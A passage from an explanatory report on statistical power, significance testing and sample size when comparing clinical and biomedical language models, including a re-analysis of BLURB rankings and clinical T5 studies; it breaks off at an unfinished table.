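On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed gain was much smaller than those sets could reliably detect. Card and colleagues suggested enlarging or retiring MRPC and SST-2. Most of the papers hadn't reported a significance test, so Card and colleagues estimated the results. About 46 percent of the comparisons had adequate power, and about 51 percent would have been significant.

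These estimates depend on how often the two models give the same answer, which papers rarely report. Card and colleagues obtained the test answers of ten strong models and fitted an equation that predicts agreement from accuracy. If the weaker model is 85 percent accurate and the other is one point better, the equation predicts that they give the same answer on about 90 percent of examples, so the estimates above assume that they differ on 10 percent. The equation was fitted to general models on English yes-or-no tasks, so it is only a starting point for clinical data.

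A better estimate comes from running both models on a validation set. Card and colleagues checked this on submissions to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension leaderboard. Agreement rates on the validation and test data were almost perfectly correlated (0.99). Based on validation results, 19 of 143 submissions improved on the previous best by enough to give the significance test 80 percent power. Of those 19, 14 (74 percent) showed a significant improvement on the test data, close to the expected share.

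### When planning goes wrong

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns of a shortcut that halves the calculated sample size. If two models have true accuracies of 65 and 60 percent, and the correlation between their right and wrong answers is 0.3, the correct sample size is 1,028. A researcher might instead use a formula that includes the variance of only one model's score, which gives 736, and then multiply by one minus the correlation to account for the pairing, which gives 515. The mistake matters most for close comparisons, where the correct sample size is already hard to reach.

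Ignoring the pairing overestimates the number of examples needed. Kotawala compared five general models on four tasks and found that a formula for separate test sets gave sample sizes about twice as large as the paired formula did (a median of 2.15 times). The paired formula also worked on real answers. For three pairs of models, Kotawala repeatedly drew the number of questions it recommended, and McNemar's test detected the gap in 80 to 83 percent of the draws.

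Kotawala called a gap resolved if the test set was large enough to detect a true gap of that size with 80 percent power. All seven gaps of two points or less were unresolved, as were 4 of the 10 gaps between two and five points. All 23 larger gaps were resolved. This standard is stricter than statistical significance, since it requires a p-value of about 0.005 or less. On one task with 10,042 questions, a gap of 0.46 points had a p-value of 0.049, yet the test had only about half the questions needed to resolve it. Kotawala stresses that an unresolved gap doesn't mean the models are equal.

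Related examples raise the requirement further. The number of examples must be multiplied by the design effect, which here depends on how strongly the difference between the models clusters. In MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, two neighbouring models on the leaderboard were 6.6 points apart. Detecting that gap would take 432 independent questions, but 13,621 after allowing for clustering by subject, because the lead came mostly from a few subjects. A comparison of clinical models could have the same problem if one model's advantage came mainly from one hospital's notes or one type of report.

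Zhuang and colleagues recommend that researchers write down the number of test items and the highest plausible disagreement rate before running a comparison, then check that rate against the data. In their own pilot study, they compared four general models with compressed versions of the same models on 500 questions from each of four tests. The largest gap was 3.2 points. The minimum detectable difference is 4.0 points if the versions disagree on 10 percent of questions and 2.8 points if they disagree on 5 percent. They had not saved the individual answers, so they couldn't check which rate applied.

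### How many training runs

A claim about a training method needs enough runs as well as enough test examples. If each model has a seed standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of k runs has a variance of 2s²/k. The same reasoning as before gives

runs per model = 15.7 × s² / g²

With a seed standard deviation of one point, detecting a one-point gain takes about 16 runs per model and detecting a two-point gain takes about 4. The formula assumes that researchers already know the standard deviation. If they estimate it from the same runs, a t-test needs 17 and 6 runs per model, respectively. Five runs per model, a common number, can reliably detect a gain of about two points.

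Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, set out this calculation for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error and results vary a lot between seeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) applies it to language models that carry out multi-step tasks. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a two-point gain takes 9 runs per system for 80 percent power and 15 for 95 percent. By the same formula, detecting a one-point gain with 80 percent power would take 36. This standard deviation is realistic for clinical work, since Weng and colleagues found a median of 1.5 points for radiology models trained on 840 reports or fewer.

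To detect a one-point gain, a study needs a standard error of the difference of at most 0.36 points, and both the choice of test examples and the choice of training seeds contribute to that error. With 7,800 examples, the choice of examples alone produces a standard error of 0.36 points, as does the choice of seeds with 16 runs per model. A study with 7,800 examples and 16 runs per model would therefore have a minimum detectable difference of about 1.4 points. Detecting a one-point gain would take about twice as many of each, for example 15,700 examples and 32 runs per model.

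On existing clinical test sets, extra runs can lower the minimum detectable difference only by a limited amount. With 10 percent discordance, a seed standard deviation of one point and five runs per model, that difference is 2.9 points on MedNLI. Unlimited runs would lower it to 2.3 points. On the smoking records, they would lower it only from 8.5 points to 8.4.

The same limit applies to models whose answers vary when a question is repeated. In an example from Miller with two such models and 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the small number of questions.

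### Why weak studies exaggerate

A study with low power usually misses a true gain. When its result is significant, the estimate is usually too large and can have the wrong sign. Statisticians call these errors Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign).

Suppose a clinical model is truly one point better than a general one and the two differ on 10 percent of DiaMed's 154 cases. The standard error of the lead is about 2.5 points, so a lead must be at least 5 points to be significant. Any significant result in the clinical model's favour therefore overstates its advantage at least fivefold. By the normal approximation, the study has a 7 percent chance of finding a significant difference in either direction. Such differences average about 6 points in size, and about one in seven favours the general model.

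*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a similar example that Gelman and Carlin published in 2014. With 6 percent power, the average significant effect was 9.7 times the true one, and 24 percent of significant effects had the wrong sign. As power rises, sign errors quickly become rare, but exaggeration declines more slowly. In simulations of psychology experiments, *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) found about 3 percent wrong signs at 10 percent power, and an average exaggeration of 1.58 times even at 40 percent power. In Card and colleagues' example, the exaggeration of a two-point gain fell from a factor of 1.9 with 500 test examples to 1.1 with 2,000.

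If researchers published every result, the overestimates and underestimates from small samples would cancel out on average. Publishing only the favorable ones biases the average upward, even if no one applies a significance test. In the DiaMed example, if teams published only when their clinical model came out ahead, the average published lead would be about 2.4 points instead of one.

An exaggerated result can also lead researchers to make the next study too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* describes researchers who plan a confirmatory trial around an inflated first estimate, enrol too few patients and get a negative result. The same can happen with language models. A team that read about a 6-point gain on 154 cases would calculate that about 210 cases were enough to confirm it. If the true gain were one point, the team would need 7,800 cases.

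Calculating a finished study's power from the observed gain doesn't help because, as Card and colleagues point out, the result only restates the p-value. A useful calculation starts from a gain that is plausible on other grounds or large enough to matter.

### An audit of medical imaging papers

No comparable audit of clinical language models appears to exist, but there is one for medical imaging. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference in the field. Of these, 126 were about classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease, and 221 were about segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumour in an image. Two researchers independently extracted the data from each paper.

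More than 80 percent of the papers claimed that their new method beat the others and printed its scores in bold. Only 13 percent of the classification papers and 10 percent of the segmentation papers ran a significance test. The median gap between the two best methods was one point (0.01) for both kinds of paper, measured in accuracy for classification and in Dice score for segmentation. The Dice score is F1 calculated on the pixels of an image. Among papers that had a test set, the median test set size was 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

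Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated how likely each claim was to be false, meaning that the second-ranked method was really as good as the first or better. They didn't rerun any models. They used a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a range of possibilities and weighs them by the reported results. For classification, it works as follows:

1. Take the two accuracies and the size of the test set from the paper.
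2. Assume a share of images that both methods classified correctly.
3. Subtract that share from each accuracy to get the share that only one method got right.
4. Starting from the assumption that all possible true shares are equally likely, draw many sets of true shares that fit these counts.
5. Count how often the second method is at least as good as the first.

In the earlier smoking-status example, where six discordant records favour one model and four favour the other, this calculation gives a 27 percent probability that the leading model is no better. With a split of 85 to 57 on a test the size of MedNLI, the probability is about 1 percent. The calculation starts without favouring any outcome, so these probabilities are close to one-sided p-values, and applying a 5 percent threshold to them is more lenient than the usual two-sided test at 5 percent.

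Among the papers that reported enough information, the estimated probability of a false claim was above 5 percent in 86 percent of the 43 classification papers and 53 percent of the 131 segmentation papers. It was above 30 percent in 58 percent of the classification papers and 25 percent of the segmentation papers. The Wilson interval for the 86 percent figure is 73 to 93 percent.

Step 2 is the weakest part of the calculation because the papers didn't report how often the methods agreed. Christodoulou and colleagues ran five models on 12 other imaging tasks and found that two models were both right on a median of 67 percent of images. They applied that figure to every classification paper, or used the nearest possible value if a paper's accuracies made 67 percent impossible.

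This replacement affects accurate models most. Two models that score 86 and 85 percent must both be right on at least 71 percent of images, so the procedure raises 67 to 71. At exactly 71 percent, at least one model is right on every image, and the two disagree on 29 percent of images, the most that their scores allow. Real models tend to fail on the same hard cases, so they probably disagree less often. With 500 test images, the probability of a false claim is 34 percent if the models disagree on 29 percent of images, and 24 percent if they disagree on 10 percent.

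The assumption therefore inflates the probability for accurate models, though a one-point lead on 500 images remains doubtful either way. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with agreement figures of 47 and 83 percent and reached the same overall conclusion. At 83 percent, the probability in this example is still 16 percent. In other respects the method makes the estimates too low, because it ignores variation between training runs and doesn't allow for researchers who try many versions on the same test set and report the best.

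They also calculated that supporting a 0.01 gain in accuracy takes a test set at least eight times the median size, or 4,000 images. A 0.01 gain in Dice score takes ten times the median, or about 620. The figure of 4,000 is lower than the 7,800 above because it is roughly the size at which an observed one-point lead is unlikely to be false. If the true gain were one point and the models disagreed on 10 percent of images, a study with 4,000 images would find a significant lead only about half the time.

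Some of this carries over to clinical text, where the gains are about as small and many test sets have fewer than 500 items. But the percentages don't. Two versions of BERT fine-tuned on the same notes may agree more often than five different image models, which would make a small lead more convincing. Entity recognition is somewhat like segmentation, where Christodoulou and colleagues found fewer doubtful claims because each image contributes many pixels of information. A note with 20 entities likewise provides more information than a single right-or-wrong label, though less than 20 independent notes would.

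### How to read a result of "no significant difference"

A non-significant result can mean that two models are nearly equal or that the study was too small to tell them apart. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how different language models use stored memories, tested one change to the system on 172 cases. The change made a non-significant difference of 0.009 on the main measure, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.033. The minimum detectable difference was about 0.033, almost four times as large. The paper concludes that the data fit a small real effect at least as well as no effect, and that telling them apart would take 10 to 15 times as many cases.

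Researchers need an equivalence test to show that two models are practically equal. In the procedure Krishnamachari describes, they first set a margin, the largest difference that would still count as practically equal, and then run the experiment. The models are equivalent at that margin if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. A non-inferiority test checks only that one model is not worse than the other by more than the margin. A hospital might use one to show that a cheaper general model is at most one point worse than a clinical model.

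The table shows how to read four possible intervals for a clinical model's lead, with a margin of one point.

| Interval for the lead, in points | Better than the general model? | Equivalent within one point? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 2.6 | Yes | Not shown |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.6 to 0.5 | Not shown | Yes |
| −4.0 to 7.9 | Not shown | Not shown |

The second row is consistent because the clinical model is better, but by too little to matter under the chosen margin. The last row shows the earlier interval for a two-record lead on the smoking records, which is too wide to show either that clinical training helps or that it makes no difference.

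Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose one that fits. In Freyer and colleagues' test on medical exam questions, the interval for the difference between two decision models ran from −2.51 to 0.94 points, which supports equivalence with a margin of three points but not with a margin of two. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) advises researchers to plan their sample size around a clinically important difference, but notes that the field is still working out acceptable thresholds for many measures. For many tasks, researchers therefore have to justify the margin by how the model will be used, for example by how many extra missed diagnoses a clinic could accept.

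Showing that two models are equivalent takes about as much data as showing a gain. Some researchers require the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between models to fall within a chosen margin, which matches two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level. If the models are truly equal and differ on 10 percent of examples, an 80 percent chance of meeting a one-point margin takes about 8,600 examples, and a two-point margin takes about 2,100. Krishnamachari uses the stricter 95 percent interval, which raises the first figure to about 10,500. With DiaMed's 154 cases, the narrowest margin that a study would have an 80 percent chance of meeting is about 7.5 points, even with the 90 percent interval.

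## How much of the ranking of biomedical BERT models survived re-analysis?

Biomedical models kept a clear lead over the general BERT, but the order of the best ones became uncertain. In *Towards Robust Comparisons of NLP Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Jiang and Dong (2025) analysed the scores of 5,154 fine-tuned models. They estimated that the top model on a leaderboard was 0.33 points better than the runner-up, not 2.23.

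### The benchmark and the four models

The ranking comes from BLURB, the Biomedical Language Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark. Gu, Tinn and colleagues assembled it from 13 public datasets and ranked models by a single average score (*Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, 2020). All the datasets use research literature, so the ranking does not cover hospital notes.

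The re-analysis covers four models of the same size, about 110 million weights. The first is the general BERT. In *BioBERT*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) continued BERT's pretraining on research articles from PubMed, a form of domain-adaptive pretraining. They kept BERT's vocabulary, which lacks many medical words and splits "naloxone" into four pieces.

Gu and colleagues instead started from random weights and pretrained on 14 million PubMed abstracts, with a new vocabulary built from those abstracts. They called the model PubMedBERT, and Microsoft renamed it BiomedBERT in 2023.

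In *LinkBERT*, Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang (2022) pretrained BioLinkBERT from scratch on the same abstracts with the same settings, but also used the citation links between papers. BERT-style pretraining shows the model two passages at a time. For BioLinkBERT, the second passage came from a linked paper about a third of the time, and the model also learned to tell whether the two passages were consecutive, linked or unrelated.

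### Twenty sentence pairs with a sixth of the weight

BLURB's smallest dataset, BIOSSES, has 100 sentence pairs that five experts rated for similarity. Only 20 pairs are in the test set. The score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.

Gu and colleagues average the scores within each of six task types, then average the six results. They did this to keep entity recognition, which has five datasets, from dominating. But BIOSSES is the only dataset of its type, so its 20 pairs count for a sixth of the final score, five times the weight of an entity recognition dataset with thousands of test items. The last column of the table uses the published scores to show how much each task type contributes to BioLinkBERT's 2.23-point lead over BiomedBERT.

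| Task type | Test items in each dataset | Weight of each dataset | Share of the 2.23-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition (5 datasets) | 960 to 8,662 | 3.3 percent | 0.05 |
| Finding patients, treatments and outcomes in trial abstracts | 16,364 | 16.7 percent | 0.10 |
| Relations, such as drug interactions (3 datasets) | 534 to 15,745 | 5.6 percent | 0.06 |
| Sentence similarity (BIOSSES) | 20 | 16.7 percent | 0.16 |
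| Document classification | 371 | 16.7 percent | 0.34 |
| Question answering (2 datasets) | 140 and 500 | 8.3 percent | 1.52 |

The last three rows contain about 1,000 of the benchmark's 65,000 test items and account for 90 percent of the lead.

BiomedBERT scored 92.3 on BIOSSES. The standard confidence interval for a correlation of 0.923 on 20 pairs runs from 0.81 to 0.97, so sampling error in this dataset alone gives the overall score a range of about 2.6 points. A paired comparison of two models would narrow that range. BIOSSES also accounts for 0.46 of BiomedBERT's 0.82-point lead over BioBERT.

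Small changes in fine-tuning also shift these scores. In *Fine-Tuning Large Neural Language Models for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Tinn, Cheng and colleagues (2021) trained for longer and restored bias correction, the fix described earlier for failed runs. A model pretrained like BiomedBERT then scored 93.5 on BIOSSES, slightly above the 93.3 that Yasunaga and colleagues later reported for BioLinkBERT. *Pre-training data selection for biomedical domain adaptation using journal impact metrics* (2024) left out BIOSSES because its researchers had trouble getting consistent results across runs that matched the published ones.

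The largest gap was on PubMedQA, a set of 500 yes, no or maybe questions, where BioLinkBERT scored 70.2 and BiomedBERT 55.8. The choice of questions can't explain a gap that large, but the training recipe could explain much of it. BERT models normally label the question and the abstract with different numbers, called segment IDs. When Tinn and colleagues gave both the same number during fine-tuning, BiomedBERT's score rose from 55.8 to 63.9. That change alone would cut BioLinkBERT's overall lead by 0.67 points, unless BioLinkBERT gained from it too.

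### A regression with a term for each source of variation

Sanchez Carmona and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on all 13 datasets, about 99 times for each of the 52 combinations. They varied the seed, the learning rate (how far the weights move at each training step), the batch size and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). They then fitted a mixed-effects regression, which treats each score as a sum:

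score = baseline + training settings + model + dataset + fit between model and dataset + remainder

The terms work as follows:

1. The baseline is a common starting level for all runs.
2. Each training setting adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A batch size of 16 adds 0.51 points compared with 32, for example, and each extra epoch adds 0.10.
3. The model term is how far one model sits above or below the others after the regression has accounted for everything else.
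4. The dataset term is how easy or hard a dataset is for all the models.
5. The fit term, or interaction, captures a model doing unusually well or badly on a particular dataset.
6. The effect of each setting can also differ between combinations, because a learning rate that suits one model and dataset may not suit another.
7. The remainder is whatever the other terms don't explain.

The amounts in step 2 are called fixed effects. The terms in steps 3 to 6 are random effects, which the regression treats as draws from bell curves centred on zero. The variance it estimates for each curve measures how much that source contributes to the spread of scores. The regression also pulls individual estimates toward zero when they are based on little data. A regression with both kinds of effect is called "mixed". This one is also "cross-classified", because every model is tested on every dataset and neither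 is nested within the other.

The prediction for a BioBERT run with seed 20, a batch size of 16, a learning rate of 0.00001 and 15 epochs starts from a baseline of 77.21. The seed adds 0.47, the batch size 0.51 and the epochs 1.50, while the low learning rate subtracts 0.96, for a total of 78.73. The BioBERT term subtracts 0.22, and the remaining terms adjust for the dataset.

### The results

To estimate what each pretraining method contributed, the team added the methods to the regression as fixed effects.

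| Pretraining method | Estimated gain, in points | Standard error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued biomedical pretraining (BioBERT), over BERT | 4.48 | 1.38 | 1.8 to 7.2 |
| Biomedical pretraining from scratch (BiomedBERT), over BERT | 6.99 | 2.08 | 2.9 to 11.1 |
| Citation links (BioLinkBERT), over BiomedBERT | 0.33 | 1.38 | −2.4 to 3.0 |

The first two gains are statistically significant and the third is not. Adding each model's own term to the baseline gives a second set of estimates, which the next table compares with the BLURB scores.

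| Model | BLURB score | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.11 | 73.22 |
| BioBERT | 80.34 | 76.99 |
| BiomedBERT | 81.16 | 79.15 |
| BioLinkBERT | 83.39 | 79.48 |

Only the gaps between models matter in the last column, because the baseline describes a run with no epochs. The models rank in the same order in both columns, but BioLinkBERT's lead over BiomedBERT shrank from 2.23 to 0.33 points, while BiomedBERT's lead over BioBERT grew from 0.82 to 2.16. The gaps to BERT are smaller here than in the table of pretraining methods (3.77 and 5.93 points, against 4.48 and 6.99), probably because the regression pulls random effects toward zero.

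### Does 0.33 replace 2.23?

Sanchez Carmona and colleagues conclude that the true difference between the top two models is seven times smaller than reported. However, the interval around their estimate, −2.4 to 3.0, includes both zero and the leaderboard's figure, so a two-point lead is still possible.

More training runs would hardly narrow that interval. Most of the uncertainty comes from how differently the models perform from one dataset to the next, and there are only 13 datasets. The variance of the fit term (19.81) alone would give a standard error of about 1.7 points for the difference between two models, however many times each was trained.

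The regression weights the 13 datasets about equally, whereas BLURB weights the six task types equally. When each dataset counts equally, BioLinkBERT leads by 1.88 points in the published scores, so the difference in weighting explains only a small part of the drop.

The training settings may explain more of the difference between the leaderboard and the regression. The leaderboard compares models under one recipe per dataset, which Gu and colleagues chose using validation data. The regression averages over a range of recipes, including poor ones. A learning rate of 0.00001, for instance, lowered scores by about a point on average compared with 0.00005. A developer would normally discard such settings after seeing the validation scores. If BioLinkBERT were better than BiomedBERT when well tuned but more sensitive to bad settings, averaging over all the runs would hide its advantage. The reverse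 is also possible, and one average over all settings can't distinguish the two cases.

The published scores suggest that BioLinkBERT has a small advantage. It beat BiomedBERT on 12 of the 13 datasets, which would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time if the datasets were independent and the models equally good. Two of the datasets share the same abstracts, so they aren't fully independent. The median lead was 0.43 points, close to the regression's estimate, while the 2.23-point average comes from a few large gaps on small datasets. A slight difference in setup could also produce a consistent small lead, since most of the BiomedBERT scores in Yasunaga and colleagues' table match those Gu and colleagues had published earlier and so may not come from new runs. One exception is the score on GAD, a gene and disease dataset. The table lists 82.3, but Microsoft had corrected an error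 in its GAD evaluation script in 2021, and the corrected score is 84.0.

An average over all tasks may also understate the benefit of citation links. Yasunaga and colleagues designed them to help a model combine facts from several documents, which matters much more for question answering than for recognizing gene names. They also tested the idea on general text by comparing a version of BERT trained with Wikipedia links to one given the same extra training without links. The links added an average of 2.6 points across six question-answering datasets, but 0.4 on GLUE, a general collection of sentence tasks. A regression that estimates one effect for all 13 biomedical datasets would mostly fail to detect a benefit confined to two of them.

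### The large effect of seed 47

The team used seeds 20, 47 and 59. Seed 47 appears to account for 17 percent of the variation in scores, almost four times as much as the choice of model. According to the paper, using this seed can be expected to shift a score by 6.15 points in either direction.

Across all models and datasets, seed 47 scored on average 0.21 points higher than seed 59, with a standard error of 0.88, so neither seed was consistently better. The 6.15 is the standard deviation of the gap between the two seeds across the 52 combinations of model and dataset. Both seeds contribute to that gap, so if they vary equally and independently, the standard deviation for a single seed is about 4.4 points.

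That is still far above the one point or so typical of fine-tuning, but a few unstable combinations could produce it. If seed 47 differed from seed 59 by 22 points in four combinations and not at all in the other 48, the standard deviation would be about 6.15. Swings of that size do occur on BIOSSES. One variant of BiomedBERT, which Tinn and colleagues pretrained on single passages instead of pairs, scored 0.65 on BIOSSES after the usual five or fewer epochs of fine-tuning and 75.5 after up to 100.

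Uneven coverage of the settings could also inflate the seed effect. Three seeds, five learning rates and two batch sizes make 30 recipes, and 5,154 is not a multiple of 30, so the runs can't include every recipe equally often for every combination. If seed 47 was run more often with poor settings on some datasets, the regression could attribute part of their effect to the seed.

An experiment with BiomedBERT shows how much one random seed can matter in a small study. *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026) tested whether the model screens research abstracts better with index terms assigned by experts or by software. On abstracts about opioids, the expert terms did worse with four seeds, by 0.059 to 0.127 on a scale of reading time saved, but better with the fifth, by 0.082. The average difference was −0.048 over all five seeds and would have been −0.081 without the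 fifth. A study with only three seeds could have found a much larger or smaller difference, depending on whether it included the fifth.

The regression covers only fine-tuning seeds, so a model's estimated effect also includes the luck of its single pretraining run.

### What 4 percent and 32 percent mean

The variances of all the random effects sum to 220. The choice of model accounts for 9.8 of this, or 4 percent, and the choice of dataset for 70.9, or 32 percent.

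The paper acknowledges that these shares are rough. The sum counts the variance of seed 47 in full, although it applies only to runs that used that seed. It also includes the epoch term, which is measured per epoch and so isn't comparable with the others. If the epoch term is left out and each seed, learning rate and batch size is weighted by its share of the runs, assuming equal use, the choice of model accounts for about 6 percent of the variance and the choice of dataset for about 46 percent. The dataset matters far more than the model in both calculations.

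The choice of model can still matter. Much of the variance attributed to datasets arises because their scores are on different scales, such as a correlation of 92 on BIOSSES and an accuracy of 56 on PubMedQA. A team with one task to solve can choose its model but can't switch to an easier dataset, so the relevant variance is the sum of the model and fit terms. That sum is 29.6, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

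How well a model fits a particular dataset can have a large effect on its score. On BIOSSES, BioLinkBERT scored 9.58 points above what its general level and the dataset's difficulty would predict, while on a dataset of gene names it scored 0.37 points below. The variance between models is poorly known because it is estimated from only four models. Their standard deviation is estimated at 3.1 points, but even if the regression measured each model's level perfectly, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 11.6.

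### How the 2024 and 2025 analyses differ

The same three researchers had already analysed these runs in *A Multilevel Analysis of PubMed-only BERT-based Biomedical Models* (2024). That regression also estimated the effects of pretraining methods, training settings and datasets, but it assumed that each model's performance depends on the dataset and could not separate variation due to models from variation due to datasets. The 2025 version gives models and datasets separate terms and tests the interaction between them. The interaction was significant, so the earlier assumption was reasonable.

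The newer regression explains 82.8 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 78.6 percent for the older one. Some improvement is expected from a more flexible model, so it is fairer to compare the average error in predicting scores that the regressions hadn't seen, which fell only from 2.28 to 2.22 points. Both analyses use the same 5,154 runs, so the second is not an independent replication of the first, and any peculiarity in the three seeds or the choice of settings affects both.

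The team also applied this kind of analysis to Llama 2, a larger general model from Meta. *Multilevel Analysis of Biomedical Domain Adaptation of Llama 2* (2024) adapted the model to biomedical text and found that the choice of training settings contributed as much to its scores as the characteristics of the text did. The paper tested the model only on BIOSSES, so this result also depends on a very small dataset.

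### Which claims held up

The advantage of biomedical pretraining over general BERT held up well. Both intervals in the re-analysis exclude zero, and in Gu and colleagues' results BioBERT and BiomedBERT each beat BERT on all 13 datasets. Lee and colleagues had also found that BioBERT beat BERT on all nine of their entity-recognition datasets. The main exception in their paper was a set of only 355 gene and disease relations, on which BERT scored 84.6 and the later version of BioBERT scored 79.7.

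The size of the advantage is less certain, since the interval for BioBERT runs from 1.8 to 7.2 points. The advantage also applies only to research literature. Gu and colleagues tested Alsentzer and colleagues' clinical model, which started from BioBERT's weights and was trained further on hospital notes. It scored 77.3 on BLURB, three points below BioBERT and only about one above BERT.

Whether pretraining from scratch beats continued pretraining is still open. The regression puts BiomedBERT two to two and a half points ahead of BioBERT, but the paper doesn't test that difference, and the standard errors are nearly as large. In a more controlled comparison, Gu and colleagues pretrained a model on general text and then on PubMed, using BiomedBERT's vocabulary and the same amount of computing. BiomedBERT beat it by 1.13 points, but 0.71 of those points came from BioASQ, which has 140 test questions.

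The re-analysis did not support the claim that BioLinkBERT is two points better than BiomedBERT. The evidence favours a smaller lead on most tasks and possibly a larger one in question answering, but it is too weak to establish either.

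## Does pretraining on clinical or biomedical text help smaller models that are fine-tuned?

Pretraining on clinical or biomedical text usually helps, but the size of the gain depends on which general model researchers use for comparison. In a 2023 study, T5 models pretrained on hospital notes beat the ordinary T5 by one to six points. A later study compared them with a stronger general model, and their lead was statistically significant on only one measure.

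### Hospital notes against web text

T5 is a family of general models that Google pretrained mostly on web pages. BERT labels a text or the words in it, whereas T5 writes its answer as text. In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, Lehman and colleagues (2023) considered a hospital choosing between a general model and a specialized one. They pretrained two T5 models from random weights on the notes in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two releases of the Boston hospital database. The notes come to only about 2 billion tokens, so training passed over them more than 15 times. They made a third model by continuing to pretrain the general T5 on the same notes.

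They then fine-tuned all the models on the MedNLI, RadQA and CLIP tasks. In RadQA, the model answers a doctor's question by picking out the relevant words in a radiology report, and F1 measures how many words its answer shares with the correct one. In CLIP, the model marks the sentences of a discharge summary that call for follow-up, such as an appointment or a lab test. The table shows averages over three seeds.

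| Model | Weights | MedNLI accuracy | RadQA F1 | CLIP micro-F1 | CLIP macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 81.8 | 66.2 | 76.7 | 59.4 |
| T5-Base, continued on notes | 220 million | 85.2 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 60.5 |
| T5-Base, notes only | 220 million | 85.5 | 71.0 | 79.3 | 65.2 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 84.9 | 70.0 | 77.9 | 62.9 |
| T5-Large, notes only | 770 million | 87.2 | 74.5 | 80.0 | 66.3 |
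| T5-XL | 3 billion | 86.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 64.0 |

The notes-only models beat the general T5 of the same size on every measure. On MedNLI, the smaller notes-only model led by 3.7 points, or about 53 of the 1,422 test pairs. That lead would be significant even if the two models' mistakes were unrelated (p of about 0.02, assuming a seed standard deviation of one point). The larger model's lead of 2.3 points is less certain and would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two models had fewer than about 280 discordant pairs.

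Continued pretraining helped less than pretraining from scratch, but the two models differed in more than the method. The continued model was trained on 13 billion tokens of notes and the from-scratch model on 40 billion, and Lehman and colleagues suspect they chose a poor learning rate for the continued model.

The larger notes-only model also performed about as well as T5-XL, which has nearly four times as many weights. It led by 1.6 points on RadQA F1 and 2.0 on CLIP micro-F1, but trailed by 1.8 points on RadQA's stricter measure, the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. Fine-tuned clinical models also outscored GPT-3 and a large version of FLAN-T5, which were prompted without fine-tuning, even when the clinical models had limited labelled data for fine-tuning.

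### A stronger general baseline

FLAN-T5 is a T5 that Google trained further on a large collection of labelled tasks phrased as instructions. Lehman and colleagues prompted it but didn't fine-tune it, so their fine-tuned general models were all ordinary T5s. In *Are Clinical T5 Models Better for Clinical Text?*, Li, Harrigian and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned FLAN-T5 on the same three tasks as the notes-only T5.

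| Task | Notes-only T5 | FLAN-T5 | Lead of the notes-only T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI accuracy | 86.8 | 86.0 | 0.8 |
| RadQA F1 | 73.4 | 70.6 | 2.8 |
| CLIP micro-F1 | 79.3 | 79.4 | −0.1 |

Only the RadQA lead was statistically significant, and only for F1, not exact match. The notes-only model had a statistically significant lead over an ordinary T5 on all three tasks, as in the 2023 study, but by about 1.0 to 1.5 points. Medical pretraining therefore helped, but further training on general tasks brought much of the same benefit. This is useful for hospitals because labelled everyday language is far more plentiful than labelled patient records.

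Li and colleagues tested a second clinical T5. Its developers started with SciFive, a T5 trained on research articles, and pretrained it further on the Boston notes. On the three clinical tasks, it scored slightly above or below the general models, and none of the differences was significant.

The ranking changed on research literature. On NCBI-disease, a task of finding disease names in research abstracts, the T5 pretrained only on hospital notes scored 79.1, compared with 85.1 for an ordinary T5. The clinical T5 that had also trained on research articles beat the notes-only model on the three biomedical tasks, sometimes by more than four points. It beat the general models only slightly, and not always significantly.

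### What the five-fold intervals measure

Li and colleagues guarded against one source of chance that the earlier studies had mostly ignored, how the data were split into training and development sets. They merged those two sets, divided the combined data into five folds, and fine-tuned each model five times on different combinations of folds. They scored all five versions of each model on the task's original test set.

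Their 95 percent intervals therefore show how much a score varies with the training data and the seed, but not how much it would vary with other test examples, because every version was tested on the same ones. One interval runs from 86.3 to 87.3 around a mean of 86.8. For a MedNLI score of 86.8, the choice of test pairs alone would give an interval of 1.8 points either side, more than three times as wide.

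The same limit applies to their significance tests, which were t-tests on the five folds. Overlapping training sets weaken those tests further, as described earlier. The 2.8-point lead on RadQA may also depend partly on the particular questions in the test set. The 2023 study also found a lead on RadQA, but it used the same questions.

The non-significant results also need careful interpretation. The notes-only T5's 0.8-point lead on MedNLI amounts to about 11 pairs. If the two models differ on a tenth of the pairs, the 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from −0.8 to 2.4 points, which is consistent with a two-point gain or no gain.

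### Newer encoders and the size of the baseline

BioClinical ModernBERT, the 2025 model whose chest X-ray score opened this report, outscored every other model tested on four of five tasks. Sounack and colleagues reported each model's median score over five fine-tuning runs, without intervals or significance tests. They released BioClinical ModernBERT in a base version with 150 million weights and a large version with 396 million. The table shows how far each version outscored the general ModernBERT of the same size.

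| Task | Source of the test text | Gain, base | Gain, large |
|---|---|---|---|
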